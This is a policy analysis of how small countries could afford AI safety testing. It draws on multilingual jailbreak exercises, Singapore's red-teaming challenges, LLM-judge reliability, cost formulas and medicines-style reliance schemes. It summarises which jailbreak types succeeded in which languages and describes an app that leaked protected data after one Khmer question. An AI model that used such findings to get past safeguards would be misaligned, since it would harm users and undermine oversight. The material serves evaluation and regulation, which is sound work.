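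Ireland has only about 5 million people, yet its Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 and opened an inquiry into X over the use of Europeans' personal data to train generative AI, according to the commission's *Annual Report 2025*. Ireland can do this because many technology companies have their EU base there and it enforces EU law. A company that left Ireland to escape its regulator would still face another EU authority. Bargaining power therefore depends less on a country's population than on the size of the market a company would have to give up.

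That power brings a lot of work. The Data Protection Commission received 16,160 new cases from individuals in 2025, 45% more than in 2024 (Data Protection Commission, 2026). A small country that took the lead for a whole region would need enough staff to handle the region's cases.

Penalties in smaller markets are often too low to worry a large provider. The maximum fine under South Africa's data protection law is R10 million, or roughly $600,000, although the most serious offences can also lead to prison. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

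A small regulator may also be unable to afford a court case that a large company can. The Information Regulator says it has too little money to defend lawsuits and suggests settling some cases. In January 2025 it lost a case against South Africa's education department over the publication of school exam results, and the court ordered it to pay costs. It has appealed. If one dispute with a government department can strain its budget, a long case against a frontier provider could use up much of it.

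Segun and colleagues propose that the African Union forum negotiate collectively with global technology companies, which would make it more expensive for those companies to leave. How much bargaining power a country needs also depends on what it asks for. Few companies would leave a market because they had to list the languages in which they tested their safeguards, but some might leave if they had to wait six months for a licence.

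### Should South Africa's privacy regulator also regulate AI?

South Africans disagree about which body should deal with AI. Sizwe Snail ka Mtuze, a professor of cyber law and one of the Information Regulator's first members, argued in November that the Regulator shouldn't also become the country's AI regulator. He wants an independent AI institute that would work with the Regulator when a case involves personal data (Mzekandaba, 2026, *InfoReg must not be AI regulator, says ex-member*). The president could create it by proclamation without waiting for a new AI policy, and legislation could follow.

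The Regulator treats AI as part of its existing job. In its 2026/27 plan, chairperson Pansy Tlakula describes the undignified images of real people that users made with X's Grok chatbot at the start of the year as violations of privacy and dignity. She wants Parliament to update the data protection law for AI, among other things. That would give the Regulator a larger role, though a narrower one than supervising AI in general.

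The main argument for using the Regulator is that it already has legal powers to summon witnesses, search premises and order an organisation to change how it handles data. A new body would take time to acquire such powers and put them to use. South Africa appointed the Regulator's first members in December 2016, and organisations didn't have to comply fully with the data protection law until July 2021. A proclamation might create an institute sooner, but without legislation the institute would probably depend on companies' cooperation.

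The Regulator already struggles with its current work. It enforces a privacy law and an access-to-information law, and it expects to finish only half of its complex complaints on time under each. It admits that it lacks the capacity to keep up with technology and describes staff morale as low. Its powers also concern personal data, not the quality of a chatbot's advice. Parliament could widen those powers, but it would also have to fund the staff to use them.

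The advantage of Snail ka Mtuze's proposal is that an institute could specialise in testing and pass its results to the Regulator when it found a breach of data protection law. The biggest practical difficulty would be recruiting people who understand both technology and law, because the Regulator already loses such people to private companies. Unless the institute could offer better pay, South Africa might have two bodies that lack testers.

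## Joint testing exercises and the cost of a national safety test

A country with too few testers can share the work with other countries. In the months up to February 2025, safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages. They found that safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, and that an LLM judge can match human ratings on most answers and still miss half of the unsafe ones.

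The exercise gives some idea of what a national test involves, but not what it costs. Under the assumptions below, a small authority could test one product in its main language for about $12,000. Measuring small differences between languages, for several harms and every new model, would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### How the partners divided the work

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which had a full set of 699 prompts from three public datasets: 251 jailbreaks, 148 prompts on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The test covered English and nine other languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. The partners used human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the results.

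Singapore sent the prompts to Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, two models that anyone can download. A third model labelled each answer acceptable or unacceptable. People from the institutes then graded the answers themselves, and their grade counted when it differed from the label.

Vij and colleagues count more than 6,000 new translations, about as many as nine full sets would contain. But Canada translated only 148 prompts into Cantonese and 248 into Farsi, so the real total may be nearer 5,000.

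Singapore did the most work, running the tests in all ten languages, writing the grading guide and leading the analysis. Japan co-led the exercise, supplied translations of one dataset for the other partners and repeated the test in Japanese. Australia repeated it in Mandarin, and the UK led a separate set of cybersecurity tests. Kenya graded and analysed the Swahili answers.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record of Kenya running a model in this exercise or the one that followed. They argue that a country can contribute a lot to a test without gaining the means to repeat it or to decide what counts as harm. They found no record of Canada running a model either, so national income doesn't fully explain which countries ran models. The records also don't show whether Kenya wanted a larger role.

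### Results by language and harm

Across the languages, people accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues don't say which model was which. Every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result.

Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. Safeguards on intellectual property were generally the strongest. Unusually, English did worse on privacy than the best other language, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. With only 148 privacy prompts per language, the 8% gap could be due to chance.

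| Language | Graded by | Judge disagreed with people | A result from the graders' analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantonese | Canada | 5% or less | One model answered half the prompts entirely in English |
| Farsi | Canada | 8.9% | In 21 cases the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi one wasn't |
| French | France | 8.3% | Average gap with English of about 1% |
| Japanese | Japan | 18.9% | 64% of jailbreaks worked on one model, against 26% in English |
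| Korean | South Korea | 6.7% | 98 jailbreaks worked only in Korean and 29 only in English |
| Malay | Singapore | 5% or less | Some answers drifted into Indonesian |
| Mandarin | Australia | 10.6% | The two models resisted 65% and 67% of jailbreaks |
| Swahili | Kenya | 5% or less | The two models differed by up to 31 percentage points |
| Telugu | Canada | 15.0% | More than 75% of one model's answers were in English |

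Some results depend heavily on the type of attack. In French, both models resisted more than 90% of the jailbreaks that disguised forbidden words, but only 20% of those that manipulated the format of the answer. A country that tested only the first type would get a misleadingly good result.

An answer could also be rated "acceptable" without being useful. Many Telugu answers passed because they were irrelevant to the question and so contained nothing harmful. When a prompt raised the idea of denying girls an education, the English answer strongly condemned it, while the Farsi answer disagreed only subtly. Both were acceptable under the rules, though the Canadian team thought the Farsi answer could reinforce the belief.

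Translation caused problems too. In Malay, a request to "forge" someone's handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds more innocent. The Cantonese grader, who applied Canadian law, pointed out that a prompt about getting around the copyright on T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the copyright had expired in Canada.

### How reliable the LLM judge was

The judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful details. In languages other than English, its judgments differed from people's most often on jailbreaks.

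In Japan's results, the judge usually agreed with the Japanese graders but missed many unacceptable answers. On 400 prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, they agreed 90% of the time on whether the first model's answer was acceptable, but the judge passed 40 of the 81 answers the graders found unacceptable. For the second model, they agreed 95% of the time, but the judge passed 19 of the 30 unacceptable answers. It never rejected an answer that the graders accepted. A tester who relied on the judge would have estimated failure rates of 10% and 3%, while the graders found 20% and 7.5%.

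In Swahili, the judge sometimes made the opposite mistake and rejected answers that the Kenyan graders accepted. A correction based on one language could therefore make the results worse in another.

Some of the disagreement with the judge came from the human graders. South Korea's four reviewers differed significantly on several answers, and one reviewer sometimes changed their mind on a second look. Telugu had only one grader. Graders could also see the judge's verdict before giving their own, which probably made them agree with it more often.

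The next joint exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 158 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks. Two models served as judges, and one of them officially supports only English. According to Adan and colleagues, the judges disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, and disagreement was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Swahili had been among the four languages with the least disagreement in the earlier exercise. So a judge that grades chatbot answers well in a language still needs to be checked again before it grades agents.

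Other studies are more encouraging, at least about overall agreement. In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026), a judge agreed with people on more than 92% of 1,280 answers, averaged over ten languages. But the Japanese judge had an agreement rate of 90% and still missed half of the first model's failures, so 92% may not be good enough. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports that a judge matched native speakers more closely when it only chose between safe and unsafe than when it gave finer scores. A small authority should probably start with safe-or-unsafe judgments.

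Researchers often skip this kind of check. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM judges for multilingual tests or low-resource languages. It finds that researchers tend to trust the judges too much, and that most of the papers relied on a single judge.

### What the exercise could not show

The partners wanted to improve testing methods more than to rate the two models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against treating the results as evidence that a model is suitable for release. The published results come from one run per language, and both models are now old. The partners also tested the models without the instructions and filters that a phone company would add.

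The prompts are a bigger limitation for a country that wants to know about its own risks. Most were originally written in English or Japanese, so the one person grading the Telugu answers read questions about fictional students at Japanese schools. Even if a model passed all 699 prompts, the country still wouldn't know whether it would help local fraudsters or could tell people which clinic treats tuberculosis.

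### Singapore's red-teaming challenge

Singapore's other large exercise started from local concerns. In November and December 2024, its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence asked people from across Asia to look for cultural bias in four models: Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Cohere's Aya and AI Singapore's SEA-LION. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts in subjects such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore from nine countries, and 308 people from seven countries took part online.

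Before the event, the experts chose the biases that mattered most in their own countries. India's team chose caste, which the usual bias test leaves out, and South Korea's chose physical appearance. Participants then wrote ordinary requests, without trying to trick the model, and flagged the answers they considered biased. One participant asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, one convicted of gambling, one of drunkenness and one of drug use. The model gave the first a Chinese name, the second an Indian name and the third a Malay name, which matched local stereotypes.

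Annotators upheld 1,335 of the 2,209 flags from the in-person event, or about 25 per expert. They upheld 49.2% of the flags in English and 67.2% in the regional languages. IMDA treats the gap as a sign of weaker safeguards outside English, with some caveats. But these percentages aren't failure rates, because they leave out the answers that nobody flagged. Stricter grading in English could also produce the gap, because staff affiliated with IMDA graded the English answers and each country's own annotator graded the rest.

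The challenge was much better at finding problems than at measuring how common they were. IMDA found annotation the hardest part because finding people who knew each culture, training them and checking the grades they gave took a lot of work.

The second challenge tested apps for data leaks and had more than 80 participants from 14 countries. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a participant who needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to extract protected data from an app in English. In Khmer, the same app revealed the data after one simple question. This is only one example, but finding it took very little money or expertise.

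### How many prompts a test needs

A regulator will usually want to know how often a model fails, and that depends on the number of prompts. Suppose a model fails on a share p of all requests of some kind. The chance that it passes n randomly chosen requests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

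(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 prompts and no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. The joint exercise had only 100 prompts for each type of crime, so even with no failures, the tester could only conclude that the rate for that type is below 3%. A single failure in 300 prompts raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The formula holds only if the judge catches every failure. If it catches only a share s, the limit becomes 3/(n × s). The judge in the Japanese test caught 52 of 111 failures across the two models, or 47%. If it graded 300 answers and found no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 2.1%.

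Comparing two failure rates takes many more prompts. The usual formula for the number needed in each language is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The value 1.96 gives at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For failure rates of 1% and 2%, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 prompts per language.

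| Failure rates to tell apart | Prompts needed in each language |
|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 1% and 5% | 280 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |

A small test can find large problems, such as the mostly wrong or unintelligible medical answers that small models gave in Hausa. It can't show that a model is slightly less safe in one language than in another.

A tester learns more from a new prompt than from running an old one again, although the new prompt costs more. If a tester sends each of n prompts m times, the results give about as much information as n × m / [1 + (m − 1)r] separate prompts sent once each, where r measures how similar the results for the same prompt are. With 300 prompts, ten runs and r at 0.5, the 3,000 answers give about as much information as 545 separate prompts.

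A low failure rate is also less reassuring for jailbreaks than for ordinary questions, because an attacker can keep trying, while a caller asks the health line one question. If 1% of jailbreaks work, an attacker who tries 100 different ones has a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

### What the test would cost

Vij and colleagues don't give a budget for the joint exercise, so the rates below are assumptions for a country with wages similar to Kenya's. Only the staff costs have a basis in published figures. The Kenyan data protection office spends roughly $16,000 a year per staff member, or about $9 an hour. The estimate allows slightly more than that for graders and twice as much for a skilled tester.

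| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and running the test | One tester for three months at $32,000 a year | $8,000 |
| Writing or translating a prompt and checking it | 50 words at 10 cents a word | $5 per prompt |
| Grading by native speakers | Two people, five minutes each, at $12 an hour | $2 per answer |
| Review by a doctor, lawyer or other expert | Ten minutes at $30 an hour, for one answer in five | $1 per answer |
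| Use of the model | About 1,000 tokens | 1 cent per answer |

The total cost is:

C = F + L × H × n × (t + V × a)

F is the tester's time, L is the number of languages, H is the number of harms, and n is the number of prompts for each harm in each language. V is the number of model versions tested, t is the cost of preparing a prompt, and a is the cost of getting and grading an answer, $3.01 here.

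| Test | Prompts | First model | Each later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harm, one language | 300 | $10,400 | $900 |
| Five harms, one language | 1,500 | $20,000 | $4,500 |
| Five harms, main language and mixed speech | 3,000 | $32,000 | $9,000 |
| Telling 1% from 2%, local language against English, one harm | 4,600 | $33,300 | $13,800 |
| The same comparison for five harms | 23,000 | $134,700 | $69,200 |

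In the two comparisons, half the prompts stay in English, so only the other half need translating. The cost given for later versions excludes the tester's time, which should be much less once the test exists.

The third row is the most relevant to the example country, because a tester there should treat mixed speech as a separate language.

Costs rise quickly because each language is tested for every harm on every model version. A country that tested five harms in ten languages on four model versions a year would pay about $264,000 in the first year. The largest comparison in the table would cost about $481,000 for six versions. In a richer country, wages alone could make these figures several times higher.

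Time may be a tighter limit than money. The 1,500-prompt test needs about 250 hours of grading and 50 hours of experts' time. The largest comparison needs more than 3,800 hours of grading, or about two people working full time for a year, and nearly 770 hours of experts' time.

Using the model is by far the cheapest item, at about $15 for 1,500 answers, and even ten times that would hardly affect the total. Yet running the models is the part of the joint exercises in which Kenya has no documented role. A country that can already supply graders could therefore run the tests itself through a provider's API for very little extra money, if it had someone with the skills.

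### What LLM judges could save

A judge is useful only after people have checked it in the language and on the kind of answer it will grade. The check needs enough bad answers to measure how often the judge misses them. If a model fails 1% of the time, a random sample of 300 answers will contain only about three failures. The tester should therefore collect about 100 answers that people have already found unacceptable, perhaps from a weaker model, and mix them with 200 good ones. If the judge caught 90 of the 100, its true catch rate would probably be between 84% and 96%.

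At the rates above, this check costs $900. The judge could then grade all 1,500 answers in the five-harm test in one language for about the price of using the model, and people would grade only the answers it flagged. If it flagged a tenth of them, the total cost would fall from $20,000 to about $17,000. The saving is small because the tester's time and the prompts would cost the same.

For the largest comparison, the judge would need to be checked in both languages. If it flagged 5% of the answers, it could cut the cost from $134,700 to about $71,000. But its mistakes also matter most in this comparison. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time in English and 2% in the local language, and the judge catches 90% of failures in English but only 50% in the local language. The measured rates would be 0.9% and 1.0%, shrinking the gap from 1 percentage point to 0.1.

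A tester can correct for failures the judge missed by dividing the measured failure rate by the judge's catch rate, as long as people have removed any false alarms. This works only if the catch rate is right. In the Japanese test, the judge caught 51% of the first model's failures. Applying that figure to the second model gives a failure rate of 5.4%, but people found 7.5%. The authority would therefore need to repeat at least part of the check whenever the model changed.

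### What a small authority could afford

The authority would do best to pay first for a test of one product that many people will rely on. For the health line, it could write 300 questions, some in the main language and some in mixed speech, and have a clinician review every answer instead of one in five. This would cost about $11,600 and take 50 hours of clinicians' time. If the clinicians found no dangerous answers, the authority could say that the rate of dangerous answers to questions like these is likely to be below about 1%. It would need 300 questions in the main language and another 300 in mixed speech to make this claim about each separately.

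Before writing the questions, it could hold a small version of Singapore's challenge. Paying ten nurses and community workers $30 an hour for half a day would cost $1,200. They would probably think of problems that a translated test would miss.

Some authorities could also afford the five-harm test at $20,000. South Africa's data protection division, for example, has about $55,000 a year beyond salaries. That budget wouldn't cover one round of the largest comparison, but a small authority has little reason to want one. A difference between 1% and 2% matters to a provider with hundreds of millions of users, while a regulator deciding whether to allow a health line mainly needs to know whether it often gives dangerous advice.

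Most small authorities also cannot test whether a model would help with biological weapons, because a provider is unlikely to give a model without safeguards to an office with no experience of such testing.

Repeating the health line test after a change of model would cost about $2,100, plus some of the tester's time. That is low enough for the authority to make the phone company pay, but the authority should choose the questions and graders itself.

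## Relying on another regulator's review, as medicines agencies do

An authority that tests only the phone company's health line has to trust that someone else has checked the model behind it. Medicines agencies are used to this problem, because companies often test new drugs on patients in other countries and each agency has to decide whether the results hold for its own population. An international guideline from 1998 gives agencies a method for deciding, and some smaller agencies share the work of reviewing applications.

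For AI, relying on another regulator's review would work fairly well for bad advice and less well for deliberate misuse. It also requires a trustworthy review, and no regulator yet issues a full safety review of a frontier model.

### How a bridging study works

A bridging study is a small local study that helps an agency decide whether foreign results apply at home. The method comes from ICH's *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998), usually called E5. ICH is a body in which regulators and drug companies, originally from the EU, Japan and the United States, agree on technical standards. Agencies had often made companies repeat all or much of their foreign research, which can delay new treatments and waste money. E5 starts from the premise that a company doesn't need to repeat all of that research.

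The agency first checks whether the foreign trials meet its own standards. If a trial was badly controlled, the company has to fill the gap in the evidence, whatever the local population is like.

Next, the agency considers why patients in its country might respond differently. Some possible reasons are physical, such as genes, body weight and kidney function. Others come from culture and surroundings, such as diet, smoking and medical practice. ICH also lists language as a cultural factor.

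The agency also looks at the drug itself. Populations are more likely to respond differently if a small change in dose has a large effect, if the safe range of doses is narrow, or if the body breaks the drug down with an enzyme that varies genetically. One known difference is that ACE inhibitors lower blood pressure less in Black patients.

These judgements determine how much local research the company must do. If the drug's effects are unlikely to vary and doctors in both places practise similarly, the agency may need no local study. If the effects could vary but the drug belongs to a familiar class, a short study of its effect on the body may be enough. The agency will usually want a controlled trial in patients if it doubts the dose, if the class of drug is new to the country, or if local doctors combine the drug with different treatments.

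One successful trial should normally be enough. If patients respond much as those abroad did, the agency can accept the foreign data. If patients do equally well but on a different dose, it can often accept the data and change the dose. If the trial fails to confirm that the drug is safe and effective, the company has to run more trials.

A study can be large enough to show that a drug works but too small to detect its dangers. ICH estimates that a study generally needs about 300 patients to assess serious side effects that occur in about 1% of patients. The proposed test of the health line uses 300 questions for the same reason.

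### What reliance involves

Reliance uses the work of other regulators rather than the company evidence used in bridging. Under the World Health Organization's definition, given in a presentation by Sillo (2024), an authority that practises reliance "takes into account and gives significant weight to" assessments from elsewhere. It still makes its own decision and is responsible for it.

WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) advises authorities to use others' work where they can and concentrate on what only they can do. For medicines, that includes watching for side effects, checking products on sale, and overseeing local manufacturers and distributors. For AI, the example country's authority could rely on a foreign regulator to test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, which it can't find out itself. It could then concentrate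 on problems a foreign regulator is unlikely to check for, such as the health line sending callers to a clinic that has closed.

Reliance can be quick when the national authority can see the full review. Under its shared procedure for diagnostic tests, WHO assesses a product and, with the manufacturer's consent, gives its report to national authorities in confidence. WHO reports that 41 authorities participate and that 38 products have been registered this way, in an average of 71 days against a target of 90.

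Medical devices are a closer comparison to AI models than medicines are, because manufacturers update devices more often. In its guidance on reliance, IMDRF (2026), an international forum of device regulators, cites rapid development and regulators' limited resources as reasons to use trusted partners' work.

### Shared review in southern Africa

ZaZiBoNa is a scheme in which southern African medicines agencies review applications together. Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia founded it and held its first meeting in Windhoek in October 2013. Agencies in the region had large backlogs, lost trained staff and couldn't assess some types of product, according to *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative*. Data protection authorities in Kenya and South Africa have similar trouble keeping staff.

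All 16 countries of the Southern African Development Community now take part in joint reviews of medicines, though only nine are active members with the capacity to assess applications and inspect factories. Under the procedure described in *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa*, a company applies to at least two countries at the same time and pays each one's fee. One agency leads the assessment and another supports it. Assessors from all the active members then discuss the report and produce a recommendation and a single list of questions for the company. Each country makes its own final decision, because no regional law allows central approval.

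By December 2021 the scheme had assessed 333 applications, or about 40 a year. The median time to a recommendation was 12 months, which *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative* describes as much shorter than some members' national procedures. *Evaluation of the Performance of the South Africa Regulatory Agency* found that South Africa's median time for approving new active substances was more than four years, almost five times ZaZiBoNa's target of 330 days. This comparison favors ZaZiBoNa because it uses the scheme's target rather than its actual time, and because most of the scheme's applications were for generic copies of existing drugs rather than new ones.

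After a shared review recommends a medicine, each country must still authorise it, and a delay at this step can use up much of the time saved by sharing the review. *Evaluation of the Review Models and Approval Timelines* reports that the target for this step was 14 days in South Africa and 60 in Zimbabwe, while in Mozambique the step took more than 180 days.

The African Medicines Agency is meant to extend cooperation to the whole continent. The African Union adopted its treaty in 2019, which came into force in November 2021 after 15 countries ratified it. The Malabo Convention took much longer to come into force. The agency's role is to coordinate and support national authorities, including through joint reviews, rather than to replace them. ZaZiBoNa has been running for much longer, so its figures are a better guide to what cooperation can achieve.

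### Whose review of an AI model could a country rely on?

The EU's AI Office, which looks like the obvious regulator to rely on, receives the company's own Model Report but doesn't approve the model. So, unlike a medicine, a model can be on the EU market without a regulator having judged it safe.

The public sees at most a summary of that report, but the company is free to share the full document. A smaller country could therefore require a copy, though its regulator would still be relying on the company's account.

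California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, makes more information public. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026). But a framework is a plan and doesn't give test results for any particular language. When developers release a new frontier model, SB 53 also requires them to list the languages it supports, but not the languages in which they tested its safeguards.

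Safety institutes have tested some models too. In late 2024, the British and US institutes published joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests focused on dangerous capabilities such as hacking and biology, which a small country is least able to test for itself. But in August 2026 the White House declined to release its framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Without its criteria, another government can't tell what a good result would mean.

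### The new American auditors

Private auditors may soon produce more reviews. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Each company promised to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether its safety controls work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

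The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. They will have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027 and aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Very little of this has to become public. Each company is due to announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. Under the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditors' findings go to an independent committee of the company's board. The White House wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* doesn't mention publishing those findings. A regulator in another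 country may therefore learn that an audit took place but not what the auditor examined or found.

The accord also doesn't define who can be an auditor, what makes one independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might choose a narrow scope, and customers might then mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and could gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the gaps are easy to see in the accord's wording.

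OpenAI has gone further than the accord's minimum by naming its assessors and describing how they will work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce and sets rules for them that cover publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce intends to inform the public as well as OpenAI.

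OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and considers it plausible that the pilot meets OpenAI's commitments under the accord, but not Altman's earlier pledge.

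Companies may also influence what assessors publish. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) relays a Reuters report that both companies sought control over auditors' publications. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information. Some cuts are reasonable, since a report could reveal how to bypass a safeguard. But if a company can remove unfavourable findings, a foreign regulator should give the published version less weight.

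Even a candid report from these assessors would probably help with only part of the example country's problem. The accord's examples of risks include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems, but not medical advice in a low-resource language. The authority could rely on a good audit for the listed risks but would still need its own evidence about the health line.

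### A bridging test for the health line

The authority could adapt E5 to the health line fairly easily. It would first ask the phone company for whatever the provider and its auditors have published about the exact version of the model the line uses. If the only tests were of a larger model, the authority would have no relevant foreign evidence, just as a medicines agency can't extrapolate from a trial of a different drug.

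The authority would then ask whether the model is likely to perform differently in the country. For a health line, it probably is, because callers mix a low-resource language with English, the model is cheap, and good answers depend on local clinics and drug supplies. The model's ability to find software flaws doesn't depend on the country, so the authority could accept a good foreign result for that ability without repeating the test.

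The local study would be the test of 300 questions reviewed by clinicians, which costs about $11,600. If the answers were about as safe as those in the provider's tests, the authority could let the line open. If the line did well on routine questions but badly on emergencies, the phone company could send emergency calls straight to a nurse, which would be the equivalent of changing a drug's dose. If dangerous answers were common for all types of question, the company would have to use another model or give up the plan.

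### Four designs for a small country

The bridging test is one of four ways the example country could organise its safety checks. The costs below use the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for a country with wages like Kenya's.

A full national audit would give the country the most control. Suppose five providers each release four versions a year, and the authority tests all 20 for five harms in the main language and in mixed speech. The tests alone would cost about $204,000, roughly a third of the cost of paying the authority's 40 staff at Kenyan rates. They would also need about 10,000 hours of grading, or five people working full time. A true audit would also require access to each company's records, which the country has little power to demand.

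The delay would also be a problem. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 75 days after the one for GPT-6 Astra. If the authority held every version back for a month, people in the country would spend 40% of that interval waiting for the model. A provider might decide that 20 million potential users were too few to justify launching there.

A short local supplement to a trusted review costs far less than a full audit. Once the health line has been tested, repeating the test for a new model would cost about $2,100 and take 50 hours of clinicians' time, so five clinicians could finish in a week or two. Meanwhile, the phone company could prepare for the launch, and the provider could open its API as usual. The supplement is also easier to enforce than a full audit, because the phone company has an office and customers in the country. But parliament or the health ministry would need to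 make it a legal duty, because data protection law probably doesn't require it. The supplement would not detect fraudsters who use the same model through another service.

A pooled regional tester would follow ZaZiBoNa's example, with one country leading each test and others checking its work. Testing five harms in ten languages on four model versions would cost about $264,000 in the first year, compared with about $336,000 if ten countries each tested separately in their own language. The saving is only about a fifth because each language still needs its own prompts and graders. But skilled testers are what these countries lack most, and pooling would let them share one instead of needing ten.

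Shared languages would save more. If the ten countries had only four main languages between them, the cost would fall to about $110,000, or $11,000 each, though they would still need some separate questions about local services. A pooled tester would have to work faster than ZaZiBoNa, because after 12 months its report would often describe a model that the provider had already replaced. It would also need either a regional law or national laws in each member country to act on its results. Without them, it could publish a warning but not stop a launch.

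The least demanding rule would require the provider to disclose which languages and uses it hasn't tested. This would cost the authority almost nothing and delay no one, because the provider already knows what it has tested. California requires providers to list the languages they support, and adding the languages used in safety tests would take very little work. The authority would find it hard to verify the list, so the law should require the provider to keep the test results and hand them over on request.

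Disclosure produces no new safety evidence, and companies might meet the requirement with a standard warning that the model may not work well in some languages. A useful rule would require a specific statement for each model version, such as "no safety tests in Hausa". The phone company would then know before signing a contract that it had to do its own testing of the health line.

| Design | Cost to the example country | Delay | Coverage | Enforceability |
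|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full national audit | About $204,000 a year for tests alone | Weeks or more for each version | Many local harms, but probably not weapons | Weak, because a provider can stay away |
| Local supplement | About $11,600, then $2,100 for each new model | A week or two for a repeat test | One product in the languages its callers use | Good, because the phone company is local |
| Pooled regional tester | About $11,000 to $26,000 a year | Possibly long, unless the group sets a short deadline | Several harms in many languages | Stronger bargaining power, but needs laws behind it |
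| Disclosure duty | Almost nothing | None | Every model, but no new tests | Easy to check for a missing list, harder for a false one |

### Where the comparison with medicines fails

A manufacturer usually has to tell the regulator about important changes to an approved medicine, but a provider can often change a model without telling anyone. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, which is a related problem for auditors.

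The phone company can reduce this problem by choosing a fixed version of the model, if the provider offers one, and repeating the test before switching to a new one. It can't keep a fixed version forever, because providers eventually retire old models. The authority could make its approval expire whenever the model changes. That would be too strict for a pill, but it is reasonable here because repeating the test is so cheap.

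Misuse is a more serious difference. People misuse medicines too, and ICH counts a high likelihood of inappropriate use among the reasons a drug may behave differently in another country, but a drug trial doesn't become less accurate because criminals have read it. Someone attacking a chatbot can try new wording until something works and then share the method, so a good result on jailbreaks may be out of date within weeks. Results on advice, such as answers to malaria questions, should last until the model or the treatment guidelines change. A one-off local supplement therefore suits advice much better than misuse, which needs regular testing and a way to report new attacks.

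Medicines regulators can also use knowledge of the body to predict which drugs' effects will vary between populations. Researchers have no equally good theory of how a language model's failures vary between languages, which is a reason to require local tests more readily than E5 does. ICH accepted that regulators with little experience of foreign data might want a bridging study even for a low-risk drug, and hoped the need would lessen over time.

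### Objections to country-by-country audits

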